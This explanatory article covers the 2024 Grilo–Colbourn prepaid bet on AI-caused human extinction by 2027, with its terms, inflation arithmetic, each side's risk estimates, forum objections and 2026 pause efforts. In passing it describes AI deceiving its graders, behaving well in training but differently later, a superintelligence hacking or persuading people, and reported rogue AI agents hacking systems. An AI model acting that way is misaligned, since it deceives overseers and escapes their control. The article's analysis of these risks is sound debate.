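# The Grilo–Colbourn bet on whether AI kills humanity by the end of 2027

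## The terms of the bet and how prepayment works

In June 2024 Vasco Grilo announced that he had bet Greg Colbourn €10,000 that artificial intelligence would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. Grilo paid at once, and the money went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Colbourn owes twice the sum, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or an heir is still alive. As of December 2026 the bet is open.

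The two men arranged the bet on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. Colbourn said there that he did not know Grilo. Colbourn founded CEEALAR, formerly the EA Hotel, which gives lodging to people working on projects with that aim. He later told the forum that he would take a less active role at CEEALAR to work on slowing or stopping advanced AI, and reported donating $180,000 to PauseAI. PauseAI began with volunteers working in their free time and became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024, a few months before Grilo's transfer. Until then, Grilo had sent 78% of his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on AI safety.

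The bet grew out of a sentence in Colbourn's (2023) *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*: "AGI is 0-5 years away and p(doom|AGI) is ~90%". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work a human can, though people draw that line in different places. p(doom|AGI) is the probability of doom if someone builds AGI. Colbourn's footnote defines doom as human extinction, though many writers use the word for any permanent ruin of humanity's future, even if some people survive. In April 2024 he and Grilo confirmed that their bet concerned extinction only. Colbourn argues that the killing would be done by artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, which he expects to follow quickly once AI can do AI research. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

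### Why the optimist pays first

An ordinary bet, settled after the outcome is known, offers nothing to a pessimist who bets on extinction. The pessimist pays if everyone survives and can't collect if everyone dies, so no odds would make the bet attractive. In a prepaid bet, the optimist gives the pessimist money at the start. The pessimist can use it while the world lasts, but must return it with a premium if people are still around at the deadline.

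The premium sets the probability at which the pessimist breaks even. Suppose the optimist prepays X, the repayment is R, and p is the probability of extinction before the deadline. Ignoring investment returns, the pessimist's expected gain is X − (1 − p)R. When R is twice X, this is zero at p = 50%. The optimist's expected gain is the negative of this expression, but the optimist assigns a lower p, so both can expect to profit.

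Grilo modelled his proposal on a January 2017 bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5% a year, since $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 without any bet.

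Yudkowsky had an odder reason for betting. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, to exploit what he called Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability". He added in a comment that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. The bet is therefore a poor guide to Yudkowsky's probabilities, though it is a good example of how prepayment works.

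### From the April offer to the final terms

On 5 April 2024, Grilo commented under Colbourn's post with a calculation of the date by which Colbourn should think extinction as likely as not. He assumed a 75% chance of AGI within five years, spread evenly at 15 percentage points a year. Multiplying by Colbourn's 90% gives 13.5 points of doom a year, which add up to 50% after 3.70 years. Grilo wrote this as 0.5 × 5 / 0.75 / 0.9. Counting from early April 2024 gives mid-December 2027, which he rounded to the end of the year.

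The 75% was Grilo's figure, not Colbourn's. Grilo adjusted his numbers after a commenter, Jason, objected that "0-5 years away" does not mean certainty within five years. Without the 75%, the same calculation gives 2.78 years and an even-odds date in January 2027. Two other simplifications affect the date. Grilo assumed that extinction would immediately follow AGI, which makes the date too early if an AGI would need time to become dangerous. He also counted the five years from April 2024 rather than October 2023, when Colbourn wrote his sentence, which makes the date too late.

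Grilo then offered to pay Colbourn $10,000 immediately in return for $19,000 at the end of 2027, both in 2023 dollars. With a 50% chance of extinction, Colbourn could expect to gain $500 (10,000 − 0.5 × 19,000). Grilo, who treated the chance of extinction as negligible, could expect to gain $9,000.

Colbourn agreed ten days later. For nearly a year he had been offering on X to take a sum now and repay twice as much in five years, up to $250,000, but only one person had accepted, for about $30. He said he would give Grilo's money to PauseAI, because $10,000 there in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. He wanted to use the money to help prevent the end of the world, whereas the pessimist in Caplan's usual description of a prepaid bet enjoys some extra spending money before it. Several readers thought a loan would have served Colbourn better. He answered that banks would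 not lend to him and that the public signal was a large part of why he wanted to bet.

The final terms appear in Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024):

- Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI.
- If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they transfer €20,000 multiplied by the ratio of the US consumer price index for December 2027 to the index for April 2024.
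- They must make the transfer in January 2028.
- Grilo decides in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He leans towards an organisation, since tax would take 10% of a payment to him. If he cannot decide, for instance because he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time of the announcement was The Humane League, an animal charity.

Both men put their full names to this as what Grilo called informal signatures.

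The change from $19,000 to €20,000 removed Colbourn's small expected profit. He would now break even if the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 were 50%. By Grilo's account, Colbourn thought the chance was slightly lower, because his median date for extinction fell a little after January 2028. On money alone, the terms were therefore slightly worse than his own beliefs supported. Colbourn said in the comments that he had "made an exception on timelines" to get the bet to happen and would have been more comfortable with five years.

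Colbourn had also tried to interest Caplan in a bet in 2024, without success. On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) that he had paid Colbourn $250. Colbourn must repay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The table compares these bets. The implied interest rate is the yearly rate, after inflation, at which the first payment would have to grow to equal the repayment.

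| Bet | Prepaid | Repayment before inflation adjustment | Length | Implied real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo's offer, April 2024 | $10,000 | $19,000 | 3.7 years | 19% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, final terms, June 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 21% |

Yudkowsky and Colbourn both promised to double the money, but Colbourn has less than a third of the time to do it in.

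### What Colbourn would owe

The price index tracks what urban households in the United States pay for goods and services, with the 1982–84 average set at 100. It was 313.548 in April 2024, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), which reprints the federal series. The latest value, for October 2026, is 337.511 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The ratio is 1.0764, so a repayment at October's prices would be about €21,530. If prices keep rising at their average pace over those thirty months, the repayment in December 2027 will be near €22,300.

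Grilo specified the index as reported by FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but did not say whether he meant the seasonally adjusted or unadjusted series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against using the adjusted series in agreements like this, because it revises those figures every year for five years. The difference would have been small if the bet had ended in December 2025, with the unadjusted figures giving €20,670 and the adjusted ones €20,831.

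The bureau has no all-items index for October 2025 because a lapse in government funding stopped the price survey. If that happened again in December 2027, Grilo and Colbourn would have to agree on a substitute then, since they named none. Caplan and Yudkowsky, by contrast, agreed to pick another index or let a third party decide if there was trouble with theirs. Colbourn's repayment is in euros but adjusted for American inflation, so it keeps its value for someone spending euros only to the extent that European inflation has matched American inflation.

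### When Colbourn does not have to pay

Grilo's title is about AI killing everyone, but payment depends only on whether "Greg or any of his heirs are still alive" when 2027 ends, regardless of what happens to other people or whether AI is responsible. This wording gives the intended result in the two outcomes the men had in mind, life going on much as before and the death of all humans, but it can give an unintended one in outcomes between those.

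Grilo's title describes a bet on whether any human survives, but the condition makes payment depend on whether Colbourn or one of his heirs does. If AI kills most people but Colbourn or an heir survives, they owe Grilo the money, which fits the bet's subject because AI has not killed everyone. If Colbourn and all his heirs die while Grilo lives, nobody owes Grilo anything, even though he was right. The second outcome is more likely in a very large catastrophe. If Colbourn has four heirs and 99% of people die at random, for example, the chance that all five are dead is about 95%.

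The wording doesn't specify a cause of extinction, so Colbourn would also owe nothing if something other than AI, such as a pandemic, killed everyone. Grilo gave up very little by leaving the cause out. Caplan said in 2017 that he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The omission didn't help Colbourn much either, because he told Grilo that ASI was really the only thing likely to kill every last human.

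Colbourn would lose if an AI took permanent control of the world but left people alive, even though that would count as doom in the wide sense. He would also lose if AGI arrived in December 2027 and killed everyone the following spring.

Caplan and Yudkowsky wrote much more detailed rules for a bet of at most a fiftieth of the money. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", whatever else has happened. He also wins if a person in control of an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if someone builds one and turns it loose. The rules exclude arguments that everyone is living in a simulation, and they pass Yudkowsky's debt to his main heir only if that heir inherited more than $200 from him. Grilo and Colbourn's short condition is easier to apply in January 2028, when the question will probably be whether Colbourn is alive and willing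 to pay.

### Grilo's arithmetic

Grilo could instead have left the €10,000 in the global stock fund where he keeps his investments and donated it later. He assumed a return of 5% a year after inflation, the average for global stocks from 1900 to 2022, over the 3.67 years from the start of June 2024 to the end of January 2028. The money would then grow to 1.20 times its original value (1.05^3.67), so the bet had to return at least 1.20 times his stake to match it. Full repayment would return 2 times his stake, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment (1.20 / 2), or a 60% chance of full payment if Colbourn pays either everything or nothing.

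That leaves a 40% margin for things to go wrong. Extinction takes up almost none of it, because Grilo puts the risk at one in ten million a year, or less than one in a million over the whole period. The margin covers counterparty risk, the risk that Colbourn is alive in January 2028 and does not pay. Grilo judged that risk from what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him, and Colbourn's altruistic motive for the bet made him somewhat more confident of being paid.

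Grilo expected to get 90% of the possible benefits, or €18,000 of the €20,000 repayment. Subtracting the €10,000 he had paid leaves €8,000, or $8,720 at the rate he used of $1.09 to the euro. He reported this as the extra money the bet would bring to his chosen causes. The figure is somewhat generous because it leaves out the stock returns he had used to set his threshold. If he had invested the €10,000 instead, he would have had about €12,000 to give in 2028, so the expected gain from the bet is nearer €6,000, or roughly $6,500.

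Grilo made the bet so that he could donate more. He had grown sceptical of spending on existential risk and had come to think that animal welfare was the best use of money. He holds a form of utilitarianism that adds up pleasure and suffering, and he estimates that a dollar relieves far more suffering among farmed chickens than among people. He did not much mind waiting until 2028, because Lewis Bollard, who worked on farmed animal grants at the large funder Open Philanthropy, expected the value of the marginal grant to fall only slightly by then, if at all.

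Grilo estimated how much the $8,720 would help chickens. An earlier analysis had found that campaigns pressing companies to treat chickens better improved 41 chicken-years of life per dollar. He cut that to 8.2, following Open Philanthropy's view that further money would do about a fifth as much good, and arrived at 71,500 chicken-years. He valued this as equal to saving 2,570 human lives, a figure that depends almost entirely on his estimate of how chicken suffering compares with human ill health. A commenter asked whether he had allowed for the part of The Humane League's budget that does not go to corporate campaigns. Grilo said he had not, and had assumed the rest of its work was equally cost-effective.

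## Colbourn's case for high extinction risk and a global stop

Colbourn opened his October 2023 post by saying that people who argue against stopping or pausing AI "either have long timelines or low p(doom)". A timeline is an estimate of how soon AGI will arrive. He argued that AGI was probably two to five years away and that it would most likely kill everyone. He concluded that the only reasonable hope was for the whole world to stop developing the most advanced AI.

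### Why he expected AGI so soon

AI models trained with more arithmetic operations have tended to perform better. Colbourn thought this trend would continue until AGI, and that developers therefore needed only more money for chips and data to build it. He estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 10^25 operations in 2022.

Following the research group Epoch, he assumed that "effective" training compute was growing 10.5-fold a year. This is the product of a 4.2-fold yearly increase in the number of operations and a 2.5-fold yearly gain from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. The table applies his growth rates to his starting point.

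| Year | Operations alone (4.2-fold a year) | Effective compute (10.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| 2026 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^31 |

Colbourn expected AGI between 10^28 and 10^31, which his trend reaches in 2025 and 2028. He noted that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had reached similar numbers in two of her estimates, one based on the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. He also suggested that Google might have a cluster capable of 10^21 operations a second by 2025, enough for 10^28 in four months. That would be more than thirteen times as many actual operations as his own trend gives for that year.

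Colbourn didn't expect AI developers to run out of training data, because they could draw on YouTube, billions of phone cameras and synthetic data, and because people learn from far less data than current models do.

Colbourn thought the risk of extinction depended on whether an AI could speed up AI research, and little on whether people would call it AGI. Once an AI is as good at AI engineering as a top engineer, a point he called the "Ilya Threshold" after Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, its developers can use it to build a better one, which can help build the next, until they have ASI. He added that an AI that was very good at science might be dangerous even without this loop. Either kind could act in the physical world by hacking machinery and weapons, persuading people, or using robots and biotechnology.

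Some commenters thought Colbourn was overrating the models of the time. Benjamin M. objected to the claim that GPT-4 was roughly at human level in language, since it was much cheaper than a person and still could not outcompete people at real work. John Halstead cited a 2022 survey in which researchers doubted that scaling would be enough. Colbourn answered that the survey was out of date because it came before GPT-4.

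### Why he put the risk at 90%

Colbourn listed four problems that people would have to solve to survive ASI. He named them without defining them, but the terms have fairly standard meanings:

- Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI a goal that really captures what people want. An AI trained to win human approval, for example, might learn to deceive the people who grade it.
- Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that the AI adopts the intended goal. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI can behave well in training while pursuing some other goal that leads it to act differently later.
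- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is no protection against a user who wants to kill people.
- Multi-agent coordination concerns what happens when there are many AIs and many owners. Each AI might serve its owner faithfully and the result could still be a war, or a race in which everyone cuts corners on safety.

He called these "disjunctive" paths to doom, meaning that failure at any one of them is enough, so the total risk can be much higher than the risk from each. If the four were independent, a 44% chance of failing at each would give a 90% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.56^4). Colbourn gave no such breakdown, and the calculation assumes that every failure ends in extinction.

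He also argued that each solution would have to be nearly perfect, because a superintelligence would find any weakness. In his words, "all the doom flows through the tiniest crack in our defence". He gave the example of a method that blocked about 90% of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, which would hardly stop a terrorist willing to try ten times. He thought safety from superintelligence might be impossible, since no species has ever indefinitely controlled a more intelligent one.

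In a footnote he considered the objection that humanity survives even though parents pass on their values imperfectly. He replied that people have never faced such an imbalance of power, and that the first ASI might take control before anyone could correct its faults. But he allowed for an outcome short of extinction, in which an AI with slightly wrong values took the rest of the cosmos and left humanity only the Earth.

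Colbourn assigned nearly all of the remaining 10% to what he called exotic factors, rather than to the chance that researchers solve the four problems. For example, people might be living in a simulation, or there might be objective moral truths that a superintelligence would discover and follow. He did not think anyone should rely on these possibilities. Without them, his estimate would be close to 100%, a much stronger claim than his arguments about unsolved problems can support. When the commenter Isaac Dunn pointed out that the post did not argue for a figure as high as 90%, Colbourn replied that he believed the figure, but was arguing in the post only that doom was the default outcome, with a probability above 50%.

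### How the stop would work

Colbourn called his proposal an "indefinite global pause" in a draft, but decided "stop" was clearer. The stop might begin in one country or with a partial limit, but he wanted it to become worldwide, with no end date. He thought there was at least five years of useful safety research to do before anyone would need more capable models.

Colbourn would allow development to resume if almost all experts agreed that it was safe, or if the world's people voted for it, ideally in a global referendum. A vote could permit it even if experts still put the risk of extinction at 1% or 10%, because part of his complaint was that a few companies were gambling with everyone's lives without asking. He wanted the original agreement to include a procedure for deciding when these conditions had been met.

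Critics of pauses worry about an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and AI advances suddenly when it ends. Colbourn replied that governments would raise the limits gradually and test models at each step.

Colbourn proposed that governments enforce the stop by limiting the computing power and data that anyone could use for training. He compared graphics chips to uranium and large clusters of them to enriched uranium, which inspectors monitor without a global police state. He also hoped for a taboo like the one on human reproductive cloning, so that few people would want to build AGI. Chris Leong, who works on building the AI safety movement in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that a taboo could form in just a few years. Colbourn answered that if AGI was that close, governments would need to regulate only the leading companies and the largest data centres,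 and the taboo could come later.

Colbourn thought the alternatives to a global stop were worse. Trying to solve alignment by a deadline meant relying on finding a solution that nobody had even in theory. Using an early AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one would require an AI that was already partly aligned. He feared that people would most likely wait for a disaster to change their minds, and that the first disaster might kill everyone.

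### Objections and replies

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of doom at about 80% and took short timelines seriously, but considered global stops "basically unworkable". He is therefore an apparent counterexample to Colbourn's opening sentence. He preferred that governments enforce responsible scaling policies. Under these, a company must stop scaling up its models when tests reveal a dangerous ability, until it can show that it understands the model well enough to continue. If the leading company couldn't show this, its rivals would catch up and get stuck at the same point.

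Colbourn did not answer Hubinger in the thread, but he had already rejected such policies in the post, calling responsible scaling practically an oxymoron with AGI so close. They disagree largely about whether anyone can recognise a dangerous model in time. Hubinger said his scheme should be safe if the thresholds were set correctly, but Colbourn did not trust anyone to do that.

Halstead thought Colbourn was claiming more than he needed to. Surveys of experts and forecasters gave much lower risks, and a 1% chance of extinction given AGI would be enough to justify a stop without putting off so many readers. Colbourn said that might be true, but people who believed in a 1% or 10% risk weren't acting like it, and he would rather say what he thought. Halstead's point is a good one about policy, since 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people. But a 1% risk would not justify Colbourn's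 bet, which needs a 50% probability of extinction to break even.

Colbourn had offered $1,000 for a convincing explanation of why AGI would not lead to doom, and other people's estimates did not count. In April 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that neither side had arguments of that kind. Ngo said that Colbourn's line about the tiniest crack was a vague intuition, as was the optimists' belief that AIs would help with safety or that people would grow more cautious. Colbourn replied that his conclusion followed from the unsolved problems and the power of ASI, and that someone should be able to formalise it. Ngo answered that nobody had come close, and that the most obvious explanation was that they couldn't. Colbourn did not pursue the point. Without a formal argument, it is hard to see what could move a reader's estimate of the chance of doom from, say, 30% to 90%.

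The commenter riceissa had described AGI as bringing, roughly, either utopia (a 10% chance) or extinction (90%). The forum writer titotal objected that there were many other possibilities. AGI might stall at human level or be too expensive and unreliable to matter much, people might catch a hostile AGI early and defeat it, or a clumsy one might do enough damage to bring about a worldwide ban. riceissa admitted to simplifying but thought many of these unlikely. Colbourn did not reply to titotal. His view that ASI follows quickly from AGI answers the first possibility, but it is a weaker answer to the others, which depend on how people respond to an AI that is dangerous but not yet unbeatable.

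Robi Rahman objected to the comparison with cloning. He argued that preventing cloning doesn't require a police state because hardly anyone gains from it, whereas after 40 years of better hardware a person might get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. Colbourn answered that nobody would get rich, because they would lose control of the AGI first. That may be true, but it only deters people who believe it, and the people most tempted to build an AGI wouldn't. Colbourn's other proposal, to control hardware development as well, addresses Rahman's scenario more directly.

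### How his numbers moved

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote in 2024 that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed". His 90% figure applies only if someone builds AGI, so the two are consistent if he put the chance of AGI being built at about two in three.

He also gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. Dividing the 50% risk by his 90% gives a 56% chance of AGI in that time, well below the 75% Grilo had assumed when he proposed the bet. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over five years is about 36% by the end of 2027. Colbourn wrote in the same thread that he had a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, so these were round numbers rather than a worked-out forecast. Still, they help explain why he called the 2027 deadline an exception and would have preferred five years.

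On 5 January 2026, Colbourn (2026) argued in *AI Risk timelines* that campaigners should stop quoting the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Because everyone's life is at stake, he wrote, the deadline for a treaty should be the date by which that chance is 10%, which he thought fell within 2026. He compared this to a 10% chance of aliens landing that year, for which he thought people would prepare far more.

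The 10% came from a page that combines several forecasts into a range of dates, with about a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the range begins. Colbourn acknowledged that other forecasts pointed to 2027 instead. If the 10% were right, the bet would look poor for him. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in 2027 added another 20 percentage points. With his 90% chance of extinction given AGI, the chance of extinction by the deadline would still be only 27%, assuming extinction followed AGI immediately. In the comments, he allowed that extinction might take a couple of years, though he thought people would lose the chance to prevent it soon after AGI arrived.

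A commenter called fergusq argued that the forecasts were not really about AGI. One of them came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weak AGI", which requires a single system to:

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation
- match people on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test
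- finish the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

According to fergusq, a system could do all of this without being dangerous or able to do much else. Metaculus's "strong AGI" question, which included tasks such as assembling a model car, had the same weakness.

Colbourn admitted that he had left out the step in which AGI automates AI research and leads to ASI, and he added it to his text. He argued that a single system able to pass such different tests would have to be general. fergusq replied that a developer could train one neural network on just those tasks. Colbourn conceded this but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it. He then said that the most relevant test would be whether an AI could do AI research as well as the top people at the leading companies, but that by the time an AI passed it, it might be too late to stop. fergusq thought forecasters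 should ask about automated research directly. That would be better evidence for Colbourn's argument, which depends on automated research and not on video games.

### His projection against the evidence of 2026

Effective compute is difficult to check because it depends on an estimate of how much algorithms have improved. The middle column of the table, which gives about 3 × 10^27 for 2026, is the one to compare with the number of operations a company has used. Using the larger figure for effective compute would make a company look forty times further behind than it was.

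Colbourn's prediction about what the compute would produce is easier to judge. His trend reached the bottom of his range for AGI in 2025, but AGI did not arrive that year, and in January 2026 he was still warning of a 10% chance of it. The rest of his range runs to 2028, so AGI could still arrive within it.

The evidence since then is more favourable to him. He had cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, up from about an hour in March 2025. It found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would pass 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, by the end of 2027.

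In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, the threshold Colbourn thought mattered most. Anthropic is taking this possibility seriously enough to try a waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic's staff may not use the model to help develop the next one.

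Colbourn's view of the pace of AI has held up better than the doubts of his 2023 critics, even though his earliest dates were wrong. That doesn't establish his 90% estimate, because people might still be able to control a fast-improving AI. One bad sign for control is that Anthropic paused some training after hacks by rogue AI agents, as Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But the company noticed the problem and responded, which is closer to titotal's picture of early failures that prompt restrictions than to a first mistake that kills everyone.

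### Where efforts for a halt stand

PauseAI, which received Grilo's €10,000, now has national groups in several countries. It organised protests in thirteen countries in May 2024, and in June 2025 it held its largest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind's office in London. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, the central organisation could fund its British group only until the middle of 2026. A reader commenting there put the immediate need at £25,000.

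The movement has also divided. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI US as a separate organization with different leaders and a different approach. PauseAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of those leaders, saying that it condemns attacks on people's character.

Support for slowing down has spread to the companies PauseAI protests against. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, shortly after a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for a stop.

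The closest thing to Colbourn's proposal in American politics is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover much of what Colbourn calls AGI. The pause would apply only in the United States, though the government would have to seek international agreements on the ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

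On 20 October, protesters across the United States, including some outside OpenAI's headquarters, called for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*. Anthropic has since delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to 杨, but this is far short of an indefinite stop.

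Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 6 December that neither his company nor the American industry should pause alone. He would support a global pause that included China and that each side could verify, but he rated the chances of such a pause as "very low", especially a lasting one, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, through regulation in democracies and limits on China's access to chips. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to seek agreement on a global system for regulating AI safety while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, the last year of the bet.

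## Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year

In April 2024 Colbourn asked Grilo whether he put the risk of extinction so low because he thought AGI almost certainly wouldn't arrive by the end of 2027, or because he thought it almost certainly couldn't kill everyone. Grilo replied that he had "not engaged so much with AI risk" and had started his estimate from how long species usually last.

### How he reached the figure

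A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If its chance of dying out is the same every year, that chance is about one in a million (10^-6). Grilo took this as his prior, the probability he assigned before considering anything particular to AI. Arguments for a much higher risk had not convinced him, and he wanted to see a detailed quantitative model. He then divided the prior by ten, to 10^-7 a year, because people currently keep tight control of AI development.

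The division is hard to justify. The million-year lifespan reflects everything that kills off mammal species, including competition from other species and changes in climate. Tight control of AI is a reason to think AI adds little to those dangers, but it does not reduce them. If Grilo meant the risk from AI alone, the lifespan of mammal species is an odd starting point, because AI played no part in their extinctions.

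He also broke the risk into two steps. He guessed that world output had a 0.1% chance of growing by at least 30%, about ten times its usual rate, in a single year by 2027. He thought bottlenecks would slow growth more than the researcher Tom Davidson had allowed for in a model of AI's economic effects. If growth did reach 30%, Grilo put the chance of extinction at 0.01%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in ten million.

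The product is also 10^-7, but it covers the whole period from April 2024 to the end of 2027, because the 0.1% does. A risk of 10^-7 a year would add up to about 3.7 × 10^-7 by the end of the bet. The difference doesn't affect the bet, since Grilo needed only a 60% chance of full payment.

The calculation gives his estimate little independent support, because he chose the two guesses to be consistent with 10^-7. It also leaves out extinction without a surge in growth. An AI that improved itself inside one company and then attacked, roughly as Colbourn fears, might not affect the output figures beforehand.

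Still, the two steps help show how wrong Grilo's estimate could be without making the bet a bad one. Replacing the 0.01% with Colbourn's 90% would raise the risk to 0.09%. Keeping the 0.01% but treating a growth surge as certain would raise it to 0.01%. Grilo would have to be badly wrong about both steps to lose money on average.

### Which comparison to use

Colbourn replied that the lifespan of mammals was not really relevant, because there had been no significant technology for 99.99% of the past million years. He thought a better comparison was *Homo sapiens* wiping out all the less intelligent hominids, along with many other species.

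Grilo answered that he liked a post on this question, Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). Freitas-Groff collected events that might resemble the arrival of a superhuman AGI and calculated how often each kind ended in extinction or something comparable. The table gives his weighted averages for the risk over 50 years. The geometric mean is less affected by a few high values.

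| Comparison | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species dying out after a much more capable species appears | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

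Grilo's rate comes to 0.0005% over 50 years, and only the last row has averages close to it. As Freitas-Groff noted, an AGI may do more damage than those threats because it can act on purpose. The row for inventions has a different weakness, which is that its answer depends heavily on the starting assumption because no invention has killed everyone yet. Under the assumption he used, the chance that the next invention is fatal is still 0.6% after about 80 harmless ones.

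Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the comparisons. Even the lowest figure is about twenty times what Grilo's rate implies for the same period, so the post Grilo cited supports a much higher estimate than his own. It doesn't support Colbourn's 90% either. Freitas-Groff wrote that most of the comparisons did not make doom more likely than not, though his own final estimates were higher than these priors.

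He had also looked into Colbourn's comparison with other hominids. Of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, he thought *Homo sapiens* had driven perhaps one, the Neanderthals, to extinction. Changes in climate seemed to explain most of the other extinctions, and he did not count species that disappeared by interbreeding. So Colbourn's claim that *Homo sapiens* wiped them all out is doubtful. But one in 18 is about 560 times the 0.01% in Grilo's second step. Substituting it would raise the risk by the end of 2027 to about one in 18,000, which is far higher than Grilo's figure but still negligible for the bet.

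### The nuclear estimate

Grilo also doubted that modern technology had raised the risk of extinction at all. He had estimated the risk from nuclear war at only 5.93 × 10^-12 a year in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, which he posted in February 2024. This is the geometric mean of two very different numbers. One, 6.36 × 10^-14, came from fitting 111 statistical models to deaths in past wars. The other, 5.53 × 10^-10, is the product of three probabilities:

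- a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food
- a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone.

The last of these is the mammal prior again, so the nuclear estimate can't be evidence for that prior. A commenter called Michael objected that a million years is how long species last in general, not when they are short of food. Grilo replied that only a food shortage would put people in a position like that of a typical mammal. But if people are normally much safer than other mammals, the mammal prior is too high to be a good starting point for AI risk.

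Colbourn agreed in any case that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, so the nuclear figure did not touch his argument.

Another commenter argued that an estimate should average over the different ways the world might be. If there is a 10% chance that a risk exceeds 0.001%, the estimate can't be below 0.0001%, even if the risk is probably close to zero. Grilo agreed. Applied to AI, this argument is a serious problem for his estimate of 10^-7, because a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true risk is 1% a year would be enough to raise it to 10^-5.

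Grilo answered similar arguments about nuclear war by arguing that models that predict a high risk of extinction deserve less weight, because the record of past conflicts points to a low risk. That is reasonable for wars, which have a long record. Superintelligence has no such record, so it is hard to see how he could be 99.9% sure that the people predicting a high risk are wrong.

### Other people's estimates

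In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters with strong track records, and experts on particular dangers, to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median forecaster put the risk by 2050 at 0.03%, and the median AI expert at 1.1%.

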